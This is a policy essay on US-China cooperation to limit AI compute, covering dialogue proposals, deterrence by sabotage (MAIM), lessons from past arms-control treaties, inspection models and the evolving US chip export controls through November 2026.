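In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue that the dialogue should not be a negotiation. They propose that experts from both governments regularly compare how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would then adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other. They call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

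The 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons is the model for precautions that each side would take anyway. Both presidents already thought it sensible to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, so they only had to negotiate the announcement. Such precautions need no inspectors because neither side gains by dropping them.

McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same immediate advice, which is to confine the talks to safety and keep export controls off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless present McGuire as an opponent because he hopes for limits on both countries' AI. He wants pressure to eventually produce a binding deal, while they don't want the parties to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They do accept that red lines might be discussed once there is more trust.

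The Brookings approach is much easier to start and would reduce some risks, but it can't produce a compute limit, because few governments would cap their own chips without knowing that a rival was doing the same. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes a position between the two. It proposes that the governments use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research, and that they also explore a slower pace of development. If shared test results convinced both governments that the danger was serious, they might be in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to limit compute as long as the other does, and a limit would become easier to agree on.

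A disaster could do the same much faster. Chatham House expects serious international governance to emerge only after a crisis, when governments lose more by not acting than by coordinating. McGuire thinks this is possible but that waiting for a crisis would be irresponsible.

### Responding to breakout

An agreement also needs a plan for what to do if one side breaks it. The simplest response, which the model assumes, is for the other side to start racing again. In practice, this takes time. If T is 9, a cheating country must lose its advantage within two quarters, which includes the time needed to discover the breach and catch up. Finke's figure for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre is about four months, so a country that had to build one would have only two months to discover the breach. Keeping existing chips in working order, as the MIRI draft allows, would make catching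 up quicker.

Another weakness of matching is that the rival may doubt the threat when it comes from a government that signed because it thought AI might kill everyone. To match cheating, that government would have to advance the AI development it feared.

Sanctions avoid this problem and can make the cheat worse off than in an ordinary race. If they lowered its payoff after discovery from 1 to 0, inspectors would have eight quarters to discover the cheating instead of six when T is 5. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten. China also has some leverage. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, in response to American tariffs. Sanctions on this scale hurt both countries, and a government close to superintelligence might accept the harm.

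Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a more forceful response, the threat of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. The three think this threat already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and hard to defend. They want governments to make it more predictable by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside.

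Sabotage could deter cheating where the ordinary threat fails. Suppose a side that cheats receives a payoff of 5 forever if left alone, but only 1 after successful sabotage. If sabotage has a 50% chance of success, the expected payoff after discovery is 3, which is no worse than complying, so the threat doesn't deter. At 75%, the expected payoff falls to 2, and inspectors have three calendar quarters to find the breach. They would have the original six quarters only if sabotage were almost certain to succeed. These figures leave out the danger of war.

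One of Wildeford and Delaney's main concerns is that an attack could lead to war. They note that American nuclear policy in 2018 did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat of an attack. An attack might also achieve little, since the victim could rebuild or move its training elsewhere.

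Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter a country even if the sabotage would succeed. The country would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that tried would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would face further escalation. They add that sabotage could be useful even if it only slowed the project down.

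The two sides also disagree about when a rival should strike. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a missile launch is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which a normal project becomes an intolerable one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a government might not know how far its rival had got. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. It predicts that this uncertainty will make miscalculation more likely.

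Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the trigger. They expect it to take months or years, which would leave time to act, although one critic they cite, David Abecassis, fears it might take only days or weeks. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. The comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas labs already use AI to help train new models, and the change from helping researchers to replacing them may have no visible starting point.

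A compute agreement could supply some of what MAIM lacks. A FLOP limit is a much clearer line than "a bid for dominance", and inspectors would give early warning. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the more stable versions of MAIM include verification. Sabotage therefore looks more plausible as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, as in the MIRI draft, than as a replacement for one, though it would not work against a site that nobody had found.

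Other researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage unnecessary. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise making the AI industry harder to disrupt. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Protecting a data centre gives its owner less reason to panic in a crisis, but it would also shield the data centres of a government that had broken the agreement.

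## What earlier arms agreements show

The United States has tried once before to negotiate international control of a dangerous new technology while it was ahead. On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He proposed an international authority that would own or control every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Its inspectors would be free to enter any country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

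The main dispute was about who would go first. The United States had about ten bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors at the start, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead wanted countries to ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also wanted to keep the Security Council veto.

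The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received much weaker powers than the plan had proposed, according to *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026).

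Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and had no obvious wish to stop. Still, a compute agreement could easily repeat the American mistake of asking for inspections first and promising American restraint later. China would probably refuse to open SMIC's factories to inspectors on those terms. The MIRI draft avoids this by restricting both countries at the same time, although American companies would keep the better models they had already trained.

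### Battleships by ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restrained an arms race for more than a decade. It capped the total weight of each signatory's capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the most powerful weapons of the time. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five countries also mostly stopped building capital ships for ten years.

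The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any, as the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could see it, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but small excesses made little difference to the balance of power.

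After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the navies competed in cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so all five countries began building cruisers of almost exactly that size. A conference in Geneva failed to cap the number in 1927. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a cap in London in 1930, eight years after the original treaty. A cap on training runs would probably push developers towards inference and better algorithms in the same way, and AI is developing too fast for governments to take eight years to respond.

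Japan had accepted 60% of the American tonnage, although its navy believed it needed 70% to defend itself. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew they would settle for 60%. Japan's leaders also knew they could not outbuild the much richer United States. Japan's acceptance supports McGuire's view that a country will accept limits if it fears falling further behind.

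But Japanese nationalists came to see the ratio as humiliating, and the London treaty, which extended it to heavy cruisers, made them angrier. Japan demanded equality, and the other powers refused. In December 1934, three years after its army had seized Manchuria, Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. It then built the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum weight, and hid the size of its guns from the Americans for years.

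The present ratio of American to Chinese compute, about seven to one, is far more unequal than five to three. China might accept such an unequal ratio for a few years if it were desperate, but it would have strong reason to leave the agreement once it could make enough chips of its own.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly 190 countries have joined it. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

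The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. An organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made medical products, developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

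This history suggests that governments can't count on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each of 30,000 employees had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it each year, the chance of exposure in the first year would have been 95%. In fact, it took about sixteen years for someone to expose it. Most employees may not have known the full purpose of their work, and those who did knew they would be punished if they talked.

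Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that inspectors could expose the secrets of drug companies and its own biodefence research without reliably catching cheats. AI companies and armed forces could raise similar objections to inspections of data centres.

### Missiles and warheads under inspection

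The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed the inspections that the biological convention lacked. By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with a limit of 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also send inspectors to count the missiles and watch their destruction, and station up to 30 inspectors permanently at a missile factory in the other country.

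The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. Trump also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build the missiles that the other two had given up.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, it also allowed each country 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the limit of 800 guarded against breakout by stopping either country from keeping a large reserve of launchers. A compute agreement would need a similar limit on spare chips in warehouses.

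Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), and they had made 328 inspections in total before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* reports that, according to American officials, both countries met the treaty's limits by 2018.

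Russia refused to resume New START inspections in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to its main limits. According to NTI, the US State Department detected no large buildup beyond those limits but reported three years in a row that it could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit. Analysts can count silos and bombers in satellite images, but not the warheads on each missile.

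New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty that included China and also limited Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not.

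There has been little progress since. In August 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* that the United States and Russia were not holding talks and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no date for it and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals, according to CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

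China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* that China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each. The United States therefore has about eight times as many warheads as China, which is close to its lead in compute, so Beijing could make the same demand about chips.

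### When inspectors see too much

Countries seldom agree to stop an arms race, even though it is expensive and often leaves neither side safer. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country could remove this fear by letting in enough inspectors, but often refuses because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance may also see enough to help an attacker. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and defended.

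In their model, one country is tempted to build a new weapon secretly while another watches. In each period, a country that cheats has a probability λ of finishing the weapon. If it doesn't finish, the other country detects the attempt with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than after being caught and punished. Let S be the most the other country could afford to offer as a reward for compliance. If the cost of the attempt is small enough to ignore, an agreement can deter cheating when

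λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λG/S.

The left side is the chance that a cheating country loses its reward, either because it is caught or because it finishes the weapon and the other country finds out that way. Suppose G is five times S. If the cheating country has a 2% chance of finishing the weapon each month, inspectors need about an 8% monthly chance of detecting the attempt. If it has a 10% chance of finishing, they need about 44%. So a weapon that countries can build quickly requires much closer monitoring.

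Closer monitoring also improves the watching country's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, that country would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is below that level. The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. This is because monitoring could then be perfect, and cheating would only start the arms race that would have happened without a deal.

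Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors wanted to search them. But he also lived there, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

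Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of armies and air forces because it did not want others to see how poorly supplied its own forces were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard". Inspection was technically possible, since the Allies had already used it to check Germany's disarmament.

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on an arms freeze in 1964. They agreed to similar limits in SALT I in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles without entering the other country. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites weren't enough to monitor them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on more limited access. A sensor at the factory gate would show whether a departing missile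 was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

That sensor is an encouraging precedent for the slow power meters and hashes that researchers have proposed for data centres.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspectors prevented agreement in all of them. Evidence of private Soviet thinking is scarcer than evidence of American thinking, and Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race may have mattered as much to the INF Treaty as the better inspection procedures. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that enforcement isn't the first question to ask, and examines why adversaries negotiate at all.

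The end of New START inspections fits the theory fairly well, though at first it looks purely political. When Putin suspended the treaty, he complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them.

### How compute compares

Compute resembles a different precedent on each of the points that matter most for an agreement.

| | What outsiders can count | Civilian use | Speed of breakout | Countries that must agree | What inspectors might expose |
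|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials, 1946 | Mines and large plants | Hoped-for electricity | Years | Two rivals and the owners of uranium | Soviet industry and defences |
| Battleships, 1922 | Nearly all of them | Almost none | Years | Five | Little, as none were needed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Very little | Medicine and farming | Weeks or months | Every country with good laboratories | Drug and defence research |
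| INF missiles, 1987 | Bases and factories, but not mobile missiles | None | Months or years | Two, later China | Other missiles and factory methods |
| New START warheads, 2011 | Launchers, but not the warheads on them | None | Months | Two, later China | Nuclear bases |
| AI compute | Large data centres, but not scattered chips | Nearly all of it | Hours to years, depending on the cap | Two, with help from chip suppliers | Model weights, customers' data and military work |

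A very large data centre is about as easy to find as a battleship under construction. Governments could therefore limit these sites with little or no inspection, as the naval powers did with battleships. But such a limit would give developers a reason to spread their chips among smaller sites.

Civilian use is a bigger obstacle. Coe and Vaynman describe how negotiators between the wars gave up on limiting military aircraft because the factories that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Data centres can switch from customer service to a banned training run even faster. One solution is to restrict everyone, so that inspectors don't have to distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones. Coe and Vaynman consider whether a ban on making any motor vehicles could have restrained the interwar armies in a similar way, and point out that the cost to the civilian economy might have been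 too high. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on all training has the same drawback.

The speed of breakout varies more for compute than for any of the weapons, because it depends on the level of the cap. A low cap makes λ very high in the model, so only continuous monitoring would deter cheating, while spies and occasional inspections might be enough under a high cap.

The main advantage of a compute agreement is that only the United States, China and a few chip suppliers would have to agree. But China's missiles helped to end the INF Treaty, which did not cover China, and its growing nuclear arsenal has made the United States reluctant to renew limits with Russia alone. A compute agreement would therefore need a way to stop a third country from buying enough chips to catch up.

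How much secret information inspections would expose is harder to judge. Private companies own most large American data centres, and by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning civilian sites in an open society are relatively safe to inspect. China has more to lose from inspections because its government keeps more of its affairs secret. But data centre inspectors might copy a model's weights and so take the system itself, which missile inspectors could not do. Both countries therefore have a strong reason to keep inspectors away from the weights, although theft would damage the United States more than China as long as American models are better.

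### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison for AI, but they differ in ways the table leaves out. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall threefold every year, so a limit on plutonium stays useful for decades. Nobody can copy a warhead over the internet. A country with enough warheads to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from building more, which made equal limits acceptable. A country that believes a lead in AI would be decisive has no comparable point at which it can safely stop.

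People had also seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the Baruch Plan for lessons about newer technologies, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control them (reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*).

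But Zaidi and Dafoe still find the history useful, because they argue that an extremely disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis can make radical proposals politically possible. This happened in 1946, when the United States officially proposed giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements prepared the way for larger cuts and showed that bitter rivals could cooperate on matters of survival. The essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* argues that partial and targeted controls may be much more feasible than a single world authority.

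The history of arms control gives more support to limits on specific items than to shared control of a whole technology. American and Soviet leaders never agreed to put nuclear technology under one authority, but they did limit particular weapons that they could count. A similar agreement on compute would start with new chips and the largest data centres. It would slow the race to build the most advanced models, but a determined government could still train smaller ones in secret.

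## Export controls as a limit on compute without agreement

The United States already limits China's compute without China's consent. Since October 2022, it has used export controls to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese companies. Unlike the caps in the MIRI draft, these controls apply to one country and restrict only what its companies can buy. They don't limit the size of training runs, so a company that gets enough chips can train any model it wants.

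### The chip rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. It ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is nearly 16,000.

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the model it built R1 from. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule so that slower connections no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's processing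 speed but very fast memory, so it is still good at inference.

TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over foreign goods if their makers used certain American technology. It uses the same claim to restrict foreign chipmaking machines. A companion rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the controls on these machines, and in December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more machines and to high-bandwidth memory. The 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

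A company that wants to export a restricted item applies for a licence. For the best chips, BIS starts from a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. It can also review applications case by case, as it did for the H200.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The government collects this as an import tariff, so Nvidia has to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China. This also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

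The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case license review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table shows where those limits fall.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China in late November 2026 |
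|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Legal with a licence |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Barred |

The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list the buyer's remote customers in China, Russia and several other countries.

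The volume cap and the customer checks resemble parts of a compute agreement. But the cap depends on how many chips Americans buy rather than on how much compute is safe. Apart from the restrictions on military use, the conditions don't limit what a buyer may train.

Full H200 sales could have increased China's compute by about half. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, for a total of up to a million if the volume cap permitted so many. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 counts as about one. A million H200s is also more than Huawei's expected output for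 2026.

Few of these chips arrived at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American reluctance doesn't explain this very well. The US was licensing more buyers at the time (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster.

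Beijing was the larger obstacle. It wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology, so it approved imports case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. At about $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips. This fits a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

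Reuters also reported, however, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At the same price they would be worth about $18 billion, so most of them can't have been part of that quarter's sales. It is unclear who owns them. If they entered the mainland and Chinese companies used them, China's compute would rise by almost a third.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had already been refusing most deliveries.

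### What changed in November 2026

The day before Nvidia's announcement, the US government released a new rule restricting chips in other countries, where Chinese companies had been renting the compute they could not buy. The rule did not cancel the H200 licensing policy.

Chip rental grew because of a gap in the earlier rules. From October 2023, an exporter could not send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that the rule applied everywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it apparently could rent time on a Malaysian company's chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips,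 according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute. Linked data centres count as one.
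- Operators that already provide this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.
- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

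Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need about 50 years to repeat Grok 4's training run, so the rule blocks frontier training at any single site. They would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks. A Chinese company could presumably also rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected operators. Splitting the work this way would hinder ordinary training much more than inference, so the rule may slow the development of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones.

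The licence requirement also applies to chips already abroad. An operator that begins renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if it imported the chips legally for someone else (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The rule exempts recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, and requires checks on who owns a data centre's customers (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Those checks don't show what the chips are computing. An operator that claims the exemption could train a language model on the same machines, and the power sensors that might reveal this are still experimental.

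The rule may not survive in its present form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had asked Congress for a law that would. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore treats the rule as a significant expansion of the bureau's claimed authority. BIS now maintains that many of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim their operators are likely to dispute. There was also disagreement within the government. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

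China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures without naming any. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. That is around 20 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Chinese sales in its latest quarter. Kress expects no loss because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the rule will move compute from Chinese companies to their competitors.

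### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Chinese companies have several ways to get round the controls. Smuggled chips made up about a third of Chinese compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Rented compute may now be almost as important. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. That projection predates any effect of the November rule.

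Smuggling and rental can involve the same company. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents out compute from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese customers. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, five times Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales in the October quarter. It isn't known how many of the chips, if any, went to China.

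A recent study also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says the same of the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. If this is right, leading Chinese developers have used Blackwell chips despite the ban on their sale. That wouldn't prove smuggling, because the developers may have rented the chips abroad.

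China's own chips fill only part of the gap, largely because the controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit Huawei's production. The tool controls have probably been the most effective part of the policy, because an advanced lithography machine needs regular servicing and is hard to smuggle, unlike a finished chip, which fits in a suitcase.

The controls seem to have limited China's compute much more than the capability of its models. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese labs call the shortage of compute a main constraint, and one executive described the effect of supplying banned American chips as "huge, really huge". It also cites an estimate that tighter rules would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Yet the best Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Nobody can observe how good they would be without the controls, but the record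 so far doesn't suggest that export controls alone could keep China below a given level of capability.

### Leverage or containment

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls make a later agreement more likely. McGuire expects China to accept limits only when it is falling behind, and Anthropic argues that engagement on AI safety is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Japan's acceptance of a smaller navy in 1922 is some evidence for this.

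Recent events offer less support for McGuire's theory. China joined the 2024 talks while the controls were tight, and the dialogue resumed in May 2026, four months after the United States relaxed its policy on the H200. In November, three days after the Trump administration tightened the rules, Xi still asked Trump to work with him on AI safety. This does not show that relaxing the controls brought China back to the talks, because the two countries were negotiating about trade throughout. But after four years of chip controls, Beijing has agreed to talks, though not to any limits. McGuire can correctly reply that loopholes kept the lead too small to test his theory, so the theory rests mainly on reasoning about how Beijing would behave.

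The argument against the controls is that they make Beijing see talk of safety as an excuse for keeping China down. Global Times came close to saying this when it attacked Amodei's September essay. The essay called for both pacing and tighter chip controls, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China was expected to do most of the slowing. The stated purpose of the 2024 rules, to delay China's AI, makes that suspicion harder to dismiss.

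The suspicion hasn't prevented all discussion of safety. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China called for coordination on AI safety and didn't mention chip restrictions, The Straits Times reported, although such a call commits it to very little. The suspicion would probably do more harm in negotiations over inspections, because China would have to let foreigners into its data centres while one of the countries sending them was openly trying to limit China's compute. American negotiators could reduce the suspicion by proposing limits that, unlike the export controls, also slowed American companies.

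#### An independent chip supply

Critics also argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for years that if American companies left the Chinese market, their Chinese competitors would benefit. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, but the reasoning is sensible, because Huawei finds customers more easily when they can't buy better chips.

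China wanted an independent chip industry long before the current controls, though the controls may have made that goal more urgent. In 2014 China adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry by 2030, covering every stage of the supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Anthropic says that large state investments since then have done little to close the gap.

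The H200 case counts against Huang's argument. When the United States offered better chips, Beijing kept most of them out to protect demand for Chinese ones, so selling more chips might not have slowed Huawei much. It may also have been too late to try. The rules have changed repeatedly since 2022, which gives Beijing good reason not to depend on American suppliers, and the November rule gave it another reason.

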